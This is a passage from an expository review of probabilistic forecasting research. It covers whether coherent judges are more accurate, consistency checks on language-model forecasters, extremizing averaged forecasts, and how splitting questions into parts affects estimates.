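Collins and colleagues object that those studies' samples were too small to detect a modest correlation and that their measures of accuracy and consistency didn't match. Wright's team squared the errors when measuring accuracy, so errors in opposite directions added up, but averaged them when measuring consistency, so they cancelled out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to 120% on one question and 80% on the next would have looked perfectly consistent.

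Later work hasn't settled the matter. Collins and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Weaver and Stewart as evidence that the correlation exists, while Mellers and colleagues list the same study among those that found only a weak connection. Both can be right if the correlation is weak, but a weak correlation would be a poor basis for deciding whom to trust.

In *How bad is incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig question consistency as a standard of good judgment. By Mellers and colleagues' summary, they argue that people in laboratory experiments may be bored and are working on artificial problems in unfamiliar surroundings, so their contradictions reveal little about how well they judge things that matter to them. Defenders of the standard reply that professionals make the same mistakes on familiar problems where their reputations are at stake.

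Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and found that those whose probability estimates were internally consistent were no more accurate than the rest. One would expect this if the respondents knew the rules of probability but few facts about the disease.

The best evidence on the other side comes from superforecasters, who earned the title by forecasting real events accurately. Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, they had to find the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive test, given that 1% of women her age have it, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, which 40% of superforecasters got right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters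 and 11% of undergraduates. The superforecasters did best on all five problems.

Two details limit what this result shows about consistency itself. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally as far off as anyone else who got it wrong, so the group stood out because more of its members knew or used the theorem, not because they had better instincts about probability. Superforecasters also score higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster and had worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone, without training in probability, and the undergraduates had not yet finished their degrees. Any of these differences could explain both skills.

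A combined score from the laboratory tasks correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first of two surveys and 0.60 in the second. That score included other skills, such as interpreting phrases like "almost certain" precisely. The separate skills correlated only loosely with each other (0.08 to 0.39).

### Language models as forecasters

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because they can answer thousands of related questions without getting tired or remembering their earlier answers.

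De Finetti's betting argument, which gives one way to measure a model's inconsistency, also applies to prediction markets, where traders can profit from contradictory prices. In *Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies in Prediction Markets*, Lee, Grothe and Steyvers found that prices on the Intrade exchange before the 2008 US elections were mostly consistent with the rules of probability. The combined price of "Democrats", "Republicans" and "neither" for control of the House or the Senate was sometimes more than 10 points away from 100, but never for long.

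A language model that answers each question separately has no traders to correct its inconsistencies. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a model's answers. It used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better models of the time, failed the first check on more than half of the questions. A model failed that check if its answers were at least about as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

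More consistent models tended to forecast better. Across at most 15 models and prompting methods, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure. The chain-rule check predicted accuracy best, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92. The opposite-event check was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 or more on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites but a negative correlation on questions written from news articles. The researchers note that better models may simply be both more consistent and better at forecasting, so this result resembles the comparison between superforecasters and undergraduates.

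They then tested whether enforcing consistency improves forecasts. They asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, both a question and its opposite, and replaced its answer with the consistent one that would give a trader betting against the original answers the largest guaranteed profit. They repeated this up to four times, each time starting from the corrected answers. The model's inconsistency on this check fell by almost 90%, but its Brier score on questions from the news got worse, from 0.185 to between 0.201 and 0.204. Its inconsistency on the chain-rule check roughly doubled. When they instead reconciled the model's answers to each question and a reworded version of it, the score improved slightly, to about 0.175. They concluded that enforcing consistency brought no reliable gain in accuracy.

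This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the total score on a question and its opposite, but the researchers scored only the original question. If a model answers the opposite question less well, reconciling the two answers moves the better one toward the worse one. Reconciling the answers to a question and its rewording is more like averaging two attempts at the same question, which usually helps a little.

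According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models correctly handle sets of rival outcomes and cases where one event includes another. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found large contradictions in GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, even with access to web search. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points above or below 100%. For sets of three or more rival outcomes, the total was typically off by about 47 points (both figures are root-mean-square averages). The researchers asked each question separately, and a model may do much better when given related questions together.

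Their experiment is the most thorough test so far of whether removing such contradictions improves accuracy on questions with known outcomes. They took 1,587 questions from the public forecasting test ForecastBench, all released between May and July 2026, after the models' training had ended. For each one, a separate model wrote the opposite question, a set of questions about rival outcomes where possible, and a chain of questions about broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 answered them all. The researchers then tried several ways of reconciling the answers and scored the results on the original questions only.

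| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Nearest consistent set, by squared distance | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% |
| Average of ten separate answers to the same question | −6.6% |
| Smaller model trained to reconcile the answers after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% |
| The same, without training for consistency | −9.7% |
| The same, shown ten answers to one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
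| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% |

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only a little. Yuan and colleagues explain that the method doesn't identify which number is wrong. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, the correction changes both to 45%, even if the 40% was right.

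The results were similar for the opposite questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, although a consistent forecaster would have scored the same on both. The trained model improved the score on the opposites by 20%, about twice as much as on the originals.

Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers also removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best, but its lead over the plain average of ten answers was small enough to be chance. Yuan and colleagues present their method as a way to gain both consistency and accuracy, and it does achieve both, but the accuracy did not come from the consistency. When they trained the model without a reward for consistency, its forecasts contradicted each other more but were just as accurate. The model also did nearly as well when it saw only ten attempts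 at the same question and no related questions.

The trained model needed GPT-5.1's written reasoning to judge which of two conflicting answers had better support. Without that reasoning, it gained only 2.7%, about as much as the arithmetic correction.

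## Pushing averaged forecasts away from 50 percent

Averaging several answers improved the forecasts of both the intelligence analysts and GPT-5.1. But averages tend to be underconfident. When a panel's probabilities average 80%, the event tends to happen more than 80% of the time. Extremizing is meant to correct this by pushing the average away from 50%.

The usual formula turns an averaged probability p into

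p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The analyst chooses the number a, which sets the strength of the push. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, an average of 60% becomes 69% and an average of 80% becomes 94%. Values below 1 pull the average toward 50%, so a = 0.5 turns 80% into 67%. An average of exactly 50% stays the same for any value of a.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which it raises to the power a. With a = 2, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 16 to 1 (94%). Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

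log(new odds) = a × log(old odds)

Some analysts average the forecasters' log-odds instead of their probabilities before multiplying by a. For forecasts of 60% and 90%, averaging the probabilities gives 75%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 79%.

### Why averages are too timid

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent because random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle, and because forecasters make less extreme estimates to allow for what they don't know.

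The noise matters because a forecaster whose evidence justifies 95% can err upward by at most five points but downward by much more. Suppose three people have evidence that justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One gets the odds right, one makes them four times too high, and one makes them four times too low. They say 95%, 98.7% and 82.6%, which average 92.1%. The median is still 95%, and averaging the log-odds also gives 95%. Noise of this kind is therefore a reason to push an average of probabilities away from 50%, but not a median.

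The caution also affects the median and the average of the log-odds. A forecaster who has seen only some of the evidence should stay fairly close to where they started, because the rest might point the other way. If everyone on a panel does this, the average is as cautious as its members, even though the panel as a whole has seen much more evidence. Baron and colleagues imagine a panel whose members all say 60% for different reasons, and argue that someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. Suppose the event started out at 50% and ten forecasters each moved to 60% on independent evidence. A 60% forecast means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the combined odds would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The right forecast would be 98%, which corresponds to a = 10.

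*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a smaller example. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from "never heads" to "always heads" is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip and estimate the chance of heads. An expert who sees heads should say 2/3. If both say 2/3, they have seen two heads, and the right estimate is 3/4. If ten experts all saw heads, their average would still be 2/3, but the right estimate would be 11/12.

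In both cases the right estimate is higher than any expert's. If the experts' numbers were just noisy readings of the right answer, the best guess would lie somewhere among them. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) point out that averages of real forecasts improve when they are allowed to fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. They take this as a sign that people differ mostly because they have different information or interpret it differently, and less because of random error.

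### When the average is already right

If the two experts had watched the same flip, they would both still say 2/3, but 2/3 would be the right estimate and extremizing would make it worse. An analyst who sees only the two numbers can't tell which case applies.

When experts share some of their information, it can even be right to move their average forecast back toward 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives a loan example in which every default rate is equally likely at the start. Two experts each see the records of two past loans and forecast whether the next borrower will default. The first saw two defaults and says 75%. If the second saw one default and one repayment and says 50%, the average is 62.5%.

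If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right forecast is 66.7%, so the average is too close to 50%. If one loan was in both sets, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. The experts then saw three loans in total, two of which defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%. In this case the average is too far from 50%, because it counts the shared default twice.

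Lichtendahl and colleagues remark that shared information is common in practice, since experts often have similar training and use similar models. They also cite a finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, who are good at sharing what they know.

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for an amount of extremizing that is safe when the overlap in the experts' information is unknown. They scored each method by its improvement on the starting estimate, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' evidence. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees a score of at least 0.20, averaging guarantees 0.34, and extremizing the average by the right factor guarantees 0.41. That factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the panel grows. It stays this small because it has to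 work tolerably well whether the experts know entirely different things or all know the same thing.

The guarantee requires that each expert's evidence adds less when the others' evidence is already known, which isn't always true. Suppose two experts each see a random digit, 0 or 1, and must forecast whether the digits differ. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer, and no way of combining two 50% forecasts will recover it.

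Unlike the usual formula, their factor multiplies the average's distance from a starting estimate (the forecast that everyone would make before seeing any evidence) that need not be 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues make the same point with rain in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30% because it is further from 10%, but the usual formula would treat 40% as less extreme and push both down. Satopää and Ungar (2015) also extremize away from the average outcome, so their method needs two settings, one for the starting point and one for the amount. An amount below 1 moves the forecast back toward the starting point.

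Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a method that takes the base rate into account. They used data on about a million home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were bad buys. The "experts" were three statistical models trained on the same data. The method moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases and toward it in the rest. It improved the log score by about 1% over the plain average, but by only about 0.1% over a version of the log-odds formula.

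### Tests on questions with known outcomes

Most of the evidence on human forecasts comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar cite a 2014 study by Mellers and others in which extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events. Extremizing has since become routine with such data. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) used 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made on 303 questions for the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament team. The paper extremized its consensus forecast with a = 1.5, a value taken from earlier work and not tuned to these questions.

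More recent tests use language models, and their results conflict. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur and colleagues had a model with web search make ten separate forecasts for each question in a set from ForecastBench. The average of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by the square root of 3 lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging gave. Most of this gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, because extremizing hardly moves forecasts close to 50% and nearly certain forecasts have little room to improve.

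The researchers took the square root of 3 from Neyman and Roughgarden but applied it to log-odds, with 50% as the fixed point. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover that use, so the support for it is empirical. When they applied the formula to superforecasters' predictions for the same questions, the best value of a was 1.72. This fits poorly with the finding that superforecasters gain little, although the researchers chose 1.72 after seeing the outcomes.

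Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1's forecasts on the ForecastBench questions from mid-2026, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. They extremized a single forecast per question, while the other study extremized an average of ten. A single forecast doesn't combine information from several forecasts, so extremizing it could help only if the model itself hedged too much. The studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them does not show why the results differed.

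Shrinking all of GPT-5.1's forecasts by the same proportion improved the Brier score by 1.2%. The model may have been overestimating how often events happen, and a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% in both directions doesn't correct that.

An experiment in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. It combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models on ForecastBench questions, choosing each pair's weights on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. It measured how often the combination did at least as well as both of its members, and how often it matched the strongest single model in the group, which was never one of the pair.

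| Method | Matched or beat both members | Matched or beat the strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66% | 6% |
| Average of log-odds | 61% | 5% |
| Log-odds with fitted weights | 91% | 7% |
| Probabilities with fitted weights | 96% | 28% |

The fitted log-odds method can extremize forecasts because its weights can add up to more than 1. It did much better than the plain averages at improving on both members. Fitted weights on the probabilities themselves did better still. Those weights can add up to less than 1, which lowers every forecast in proportion, as in the experiment with GPT-5.1.

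### What extremizing does to consistency

The formula treats the two sides of a yes-or-no question alike, so their probabilities still add up to 100%. With a = 2, for example, 70% and 30% become 84.5% and 15.5%. The formula also keeps probabilities in order, so an event never gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

With three or more outcomes, the adjusted probabilities can add up to far less than 100%. Suppose a panel gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%. With a = 2, these become 50%, 15.5% and 5.9%, which add up to 71%. The analyst can fix this by dividing each number by the total, which gives 70%, 22% and 8%, or by squaring the original probabilities and dividing by the sum of the squares, which gives 66%, 24% and 11% (these add up to 101% because of rounding). Both methods give consistent but different forecasts, and both raise the leading candidate's 50%,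 which the formula left unchanged.

Pushing averaged forecasts away from a starting estimate, as Neyman and Roughgarden do, avoids the problem if the starting estimates add up to 100%. If each candidate starts at one third and the factor is 1.5, the three forecasts become 58.3%, 28.3% and 13.3%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. But a large enough factor makes the smallest probability negative.

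Extremizing can also magnify existing contradictions. If a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite 60%, the total is 120%, and extremizing with a = 2 raises it to 138%. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, extremizing increased the squared error on such pairs by 61%. The error on sets of three or more outcomes fell by 5%, probably because many of the totals had been above 100% and the formula lowers any probability that is under 50%.

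### Extremizing the steps or the product

For a chain of conditional steps, the result depends heavily on whether the analyst extremizes before or after multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a panel's average forecast is 80% for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 26%.

| Procedure, with a = 2 | Probability that all six steps happen |
|---|---|
| Multiply only | 26% |
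| Extremize each step to 94%, then multiply | 70% |
| Multiply, then extremize the product | 11% |

Extremizing raises the probability of each step, because each is above 50%, but lowers their product, which is below 50%. The same formula applied to the same panel's answers therefore supports either "probably" or "probably not", depending on whether it is applied before or after the steps are multiplied.

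The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain, even though a finer division adds no information. If the analyst splits each 80% step into two steps of 89.4%, which multiply to 80%, the twelve steps still multiply to 26%. But extremizing each step before multiplying them now gives 85% instead of 70%.

Extremizing corrects for panelists having different evidence, so where to apply it depends on what that evidence is about. If panelists have different evidence about each step, for example because one knows chip manufacturing and another knows regulation, the average for each step is probably too close to 50 percent and should be extremized. If they have different evidence about the outcome as a whole, the total should be extremized instead. Step-by-step estimates of AI risk often come from a single author, in which case there is no panel's evidence to combine.

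### Small risks

The formula has its largest proportional effect on small probabilities. With a = 2.5, an averaged risk of 5% becomes 0.06%, about one eightieth of the original. If the event did not happen, the Brier score would improve by only 0.0025, but the change could determine whether anyone thinks the risk is worth preparing for.

Whether the average should move up or down also depends on the assumed starting point. Suppose the forecasters would all have said 1% before looking at the evidence, and the evidence raised their average to 5%. If they had different evidence, the combined forecast should be higher than 5%. The analyst can get this by multiplying the average's log-odds distance from 1% instead of from 50%, which would lower the forecast.

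| a | 5% pushed away from 50% | 5% pushed away from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1.73 (square root of 3) | 0.6% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 0.06% | 38% |

Weather records provide a starting point for forecasting rain in Phoenix. But people disagree about the starting point for an event that has never happened, such as an AI system causing a global catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the default would push an average forecast of 5% down, while someone who thinks the default is business as usual would push it up.

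Suppose nine experts put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 50%. The average is 5.9% and the median is 1%. Extremizing the average with a = 1.66 also gives about 1%. If the tenth expert answered carelessly, 1% is the better summary. If the tenth expert knows something the others don't, both methods discard that information.

### Do AI experts meet the conditions?

The case for extremizing an average of AI experts' forecasts is strongest if the experts have different information. They share much of what they know, because they read the same papers, follow the same benchmark results and often trained in the same places. But employees of AI companies may have seen unreleased systems, and economists and security specialists know things that machine learning researchers don't. Anyone extremizing the average would have to guess how much the experts' information overlaps, and the coin and loan examples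 show that the right correction can be large, zero or negative depending on the overlap.

Experts with identical information can disagree because they interpret it differently or start from different assumptions, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they have different information. Combining forecasts based on the same information doesn't add evidence the way combining the results of two coin flips does.

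The usual alternative to guessing a value for *a* is to fit it to past forecasts with known outcomes. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customized ones that need data on past performance. Fitting *a* is a customized method. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that choosing *a* gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom. An analyst who picks the best value after seeing the outcomes will overstate how well it would have worked in advance.

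*When Do Language Models Add Value* (2026) guards against this by fitting its correction only to questions that had resolved before each forecast. It leaves the forecast unchanged when fewer than 150 such questions are available. Its formula also adds a constant to the log-odds, so the probability that the correction leaves unchanged does not have to be 50%.

Long-range forecasts about AI have no comparable record. An analyst could borrow a value of a from another subject, but that reduces accuracy even when the two sets of questions are fairly similar. When Alur and colleagues fitted their correction to a different collection of forecasting questions, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1104, a little over half the gain from setting a to the square root of 3.

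An organizer could instead ask AI experts a few hundred questions that will resolve within a year, such as whether a model will reach a given benchmark score, and fit a to those. This would show whether the experts' averages are too close to 50 percent for the near future, but not for 2050, where the experts share most of the relevant evidence and may instead be overconfident in their theories.

For AI timelines, extremizing would mostly affect the width of the forecast. If an averaged forecast gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by one date, 50% by a later date and 90% by a third, a = 2 changes these to 1.2%, 50% and 98.8%. The median date stays the same, but arrival before the first date or after the last looks nearly impossible. If the experts were overconfident, the right correction would be a value of a below 1, which would widen the range.

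## Splitting a question into parts: accuracy and direction

Coherentization and extremizing adjust probabilities that people have already stated, whereas decomposition changes the questions that people answer. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the spirit of his field as "divide and conquer", and within a few years researchers began to test whether dividing a question into parts improves people's judgments. Most of them asked for quantities rather than probabilities, because they could look up the right answers.

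### Estimating quantities from their parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put questions of this kind to 151 students at the Wharton School. Half of each class answered directly, while the other half estimated parts of the answer, which the researchers then combined. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs per Polaroid owner, and the share of packs that were color.

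The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. The table gives the median scores of the 50 students who competed for small cash prizes.

| Question | Right answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 |
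| Packs of Polaroid color film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco grown | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 |

In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, splitting a question produced significantly more accurate answers nine times and less accurate answers only once, by a trivial margin. It helped most with the questions people knew least about, although the typical answer to the split postcard question was still wrong by a factor of almost 150.

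Two of the researchers and a colleague, none of whom knew the answers, had chosen the parts. In a side test, 11 students who made up their own parts did worse on both problems than 11 who were given ready-made ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it's a reason not to expect the same gain from people who split their own questions.

Later work narrowed the claim. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question helps mainly with very large numbers that people can't picture. They re-examined problems from a 1988 study. On six problems with answers of more than seven digits, where people disagreed widely, direct estimates were off by a factor of about 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, direct estimates were more accurate, off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for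 split estimates.

They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten problems. Splitting improved the answers to five of the six problems with large answers, but worsened them for three of the four with small answers. For the number of car accidents in a year (about 24 million), it cut the error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. For the number of Argentines who moved to the US each year, it raised the error from a factor of about 5 to a factor of 47. The right answer was only 2,800, but the split version started from a much larger number, the US population, which participants typically got wrong by a factor of two.

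MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Two summaries of the evidence in that review give different figures. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report a 42% reduction in error under high uncertainty, from 15 tests in three studies. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, report reductions of 36%, 50% and 67% in three studies with 31 problems. Armstrong co-wrote both summaries and the two experiments above, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. The reviewed studies also concentrated on quantities that people could hardly guess at all, which favored splitting.

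### How errors in the parts combine

When an analyst multiplies the parts, their errors multiply too. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two parts that are each 20% too high. The product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part is too high and the other is too low by the same factor, the product is exactly right.

When a forecast is the product of several parts, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so the errors in the logarithms add up. If n parts have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of the sum is √n times that size. If all the errors are in the same direction, it is n times that size. Suppose people typically misjudge each of six parts by a factor of 1.5. The product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 (1.5 to the power √6) if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 11.4 (1.5 to the power 6) if they are fully shared.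 Most cases fall between these two.

Being off by a factor of 2.7 is a big improvement on a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of 10, as many students' guesses about film were. But if people's direct guesses are off by only a factor of 2, splitting the question into six parts improves accuracy only if they can estimate each part to within about 33%. This is why splitting did not improve estimates of the number of families.

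The same arithmetic applies to a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, which gives 53% for the whole chain. A cautious forecaster who says 80% every time gets 26%, about half the right answer. A forecaster who says 80% for three steps and 100% for the other three is also off by 10 points at every step but gets 51%. One person's estimates for the steps probably share much of their error, because the same optimism, caution or ignorance affects them all.

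### Splitting probabilities

Splitting helps less when the answer is a probability. A direct guess about postcards can be too low by a factor of 800, but a 60% forecast can't be too low by anywhere near that much. Very small probabilities are the exception. MacGregor and Armstrong's example of an extremely small value is the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million.

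Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, ran the test closest to the chain rule. Their 36 participants forecast real events. They judged some compound events directly, and they also gave the probability of one event and the conditional probability of the other, which the researchers combined. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, direct forecasts of compound events also differed very little in quality from direct forecasts of simple ones. The researchers counted this as evidence against splitting compound events, since people who judge them about as well as simple ones have little to gain from it. A study of 36 people could easily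 miss a small effect in either direction.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions over the possible values of a quantity instead of single numbers. Participants found the parts easier to estimate than the total, but splitting the question did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration. So people's sense that a task has become easier is weak evidence that they are doing it better.

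MacGregor and Armstrong found that people who split a problem into parts were modestly better calibrated because they were less confident, although slightly fewer of their answers were close to the truth. People who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. Those who split the problem expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Splitting the problem therefore reduced overconfidence from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points.

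Another way of splitting a question has a better record. The forecaster picks a related event, estimates the chance of the main event with and without it, and averages the two estimates, weighted by the chance of the related event. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a strike, and a bridge has a 30% chance of opening on time if there is a strike and an 80% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of opening on time is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%.

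In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by splitting them into parts. The split answers were more accurate by a quadratic score like Brier's. They were also less extreme and more reliable, meaning that students gave more similar answers when they repeated the questionnaire.

These gains make sense because the method averages two estimates instead of multiplying them. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error that remains after a split. For example, suppose the related event has a 50% chance, and the two conditional estimates are 70% and 50%, each with an independent random error of about 10 points. Their average has an error of about 7 points. A 10-point error in the probability of the related event moves the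 result by only 2 points, because the two conditional estimates are 20 points apart.

Unlike the strike example, which includes the case where the strike doesn't happen, a chain of steps leaves out the cases where an earlier step doesn't happen. Multiplying P(A) by P(B given A) gives the probability of B only if B cannot happen without A. If it can, the product is too low even when both probabilities are right.

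### Tournaments and language models

Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, advises forecasters to break problems that seem intractable into manageable parts. The project's results don't isolate the effect of that advice. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a training module of about an hour improved the volunteers' accuracy in all four years of the forecasting tournament, but it taught many things at once. Trained forecasters also labeled most of their explanations with the principles they had used, but splitting a question had no label of its own. Of the labeled principles, only the use of comparison classes, meaning how often similar events have happened before, was significantly associated with better forecasts.

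Experiments with language models come closer to a direct test. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers drew 500 questions at random and had a model write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. Using the subquestions improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, and it scored better with them in 94.4% of 10,000 resamples of the questions.

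This isn't a clean test of splitting, because GPT-5 did extra research for the subquestions at least two days after the original research, when more news was available. Gemini 3 Pro was also free to use the answers as it liked, and they were not multiplied together. The whole improvement came from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The measured ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083, although extra research would be expected to improve it. The subquestions may have curbed a tendency to expect too much to happen. On the full question set, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, while 29% of the events happened.

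Simply telling a model to split the question seems to do little for accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared more than thirty prompts with a plain one. Some told the model to break the event into parts, divide up the time period, or make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simple components. None of these changed accuracy significantly. Only two of all the prompts did, and both reduced it. One of those two told the model to reason with Bayes' theorem.

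### Listing alternatives raises the total

Splitting a question often moves the answer in a predictable direction, whether or not it improves accuracy. The direction depends on how the parts fit together. The analyst adds the parts' probabilities if they are different ways the event could happen, and multiplies them if they are steps that must all happen.

For lists of alternatives, the leading explanation is the support theory of Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against its rival B is

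s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

According to the theory, naming the parts of A can also bring to mind possibilities that the general description didn't, so the parts usually have more total support than the whole. Suppose "an attack" has support 2 and "no attack" has support 8, so people put the chance of an attack at 20%. If "an attack by group X" and "an attack by anyone else" each have support 1.5, and the alternative to each still has support 8, people will give each about 16%, or 32% together.

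Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about the cause of a randomly chosen American death. Some judged natural causes as a whole, and others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. The researchers did the same for unnatural causes, split into accidents, homicide and the rest.

| Cause of death | One question | Sum of three parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
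| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Splitting raised the students' totals for both natural and unnatural deaths. This made the total for natural deaths more accurate and the total for unnatural deaths less accurate. Someone who assumed the higher total was better because it came from more careful thinking would have been badly wrong about unnatural deaths.

Forecasts show the same effect. In two experiments from 2005, described in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel asked some undergraduates for the probability of a future terrorist attack, and others for the probabilities of an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by people with no connection to Al Qaeda. The second group's two probabilities added up to 2.4 times the first group's probability. Support theory also predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to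 about 100%, however far the sum is from 100% when there are more options. This fits the intelligence analysts whose probabilities for four tribes added up to more than 150%.

Making people's probabilities add up to 100% doesn't remove the effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. They gave people a tree of reasons why a car won't start, with branches such as the battery and the fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree gave the last branch 7.8%. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so those problems now belonged under "all other problems". Its probability should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it 14.0%. Both groups' probabilities added up to 100%. Professional mechanics made the same error.

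Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) call this pattern partition dependence. They argue that people begin by spreading probability evenly over the categories they see and then adjust too little. With five categories, each starts at 20%. If the analyst splits one of them into three, there are seven categories, and the three pieces together start at 43%. The organizer of a forecast can therefore make an outcome look more likely by dividing it more finely than the others. This bias should be strongest where people know least, because they have little reason to move from the starting point.

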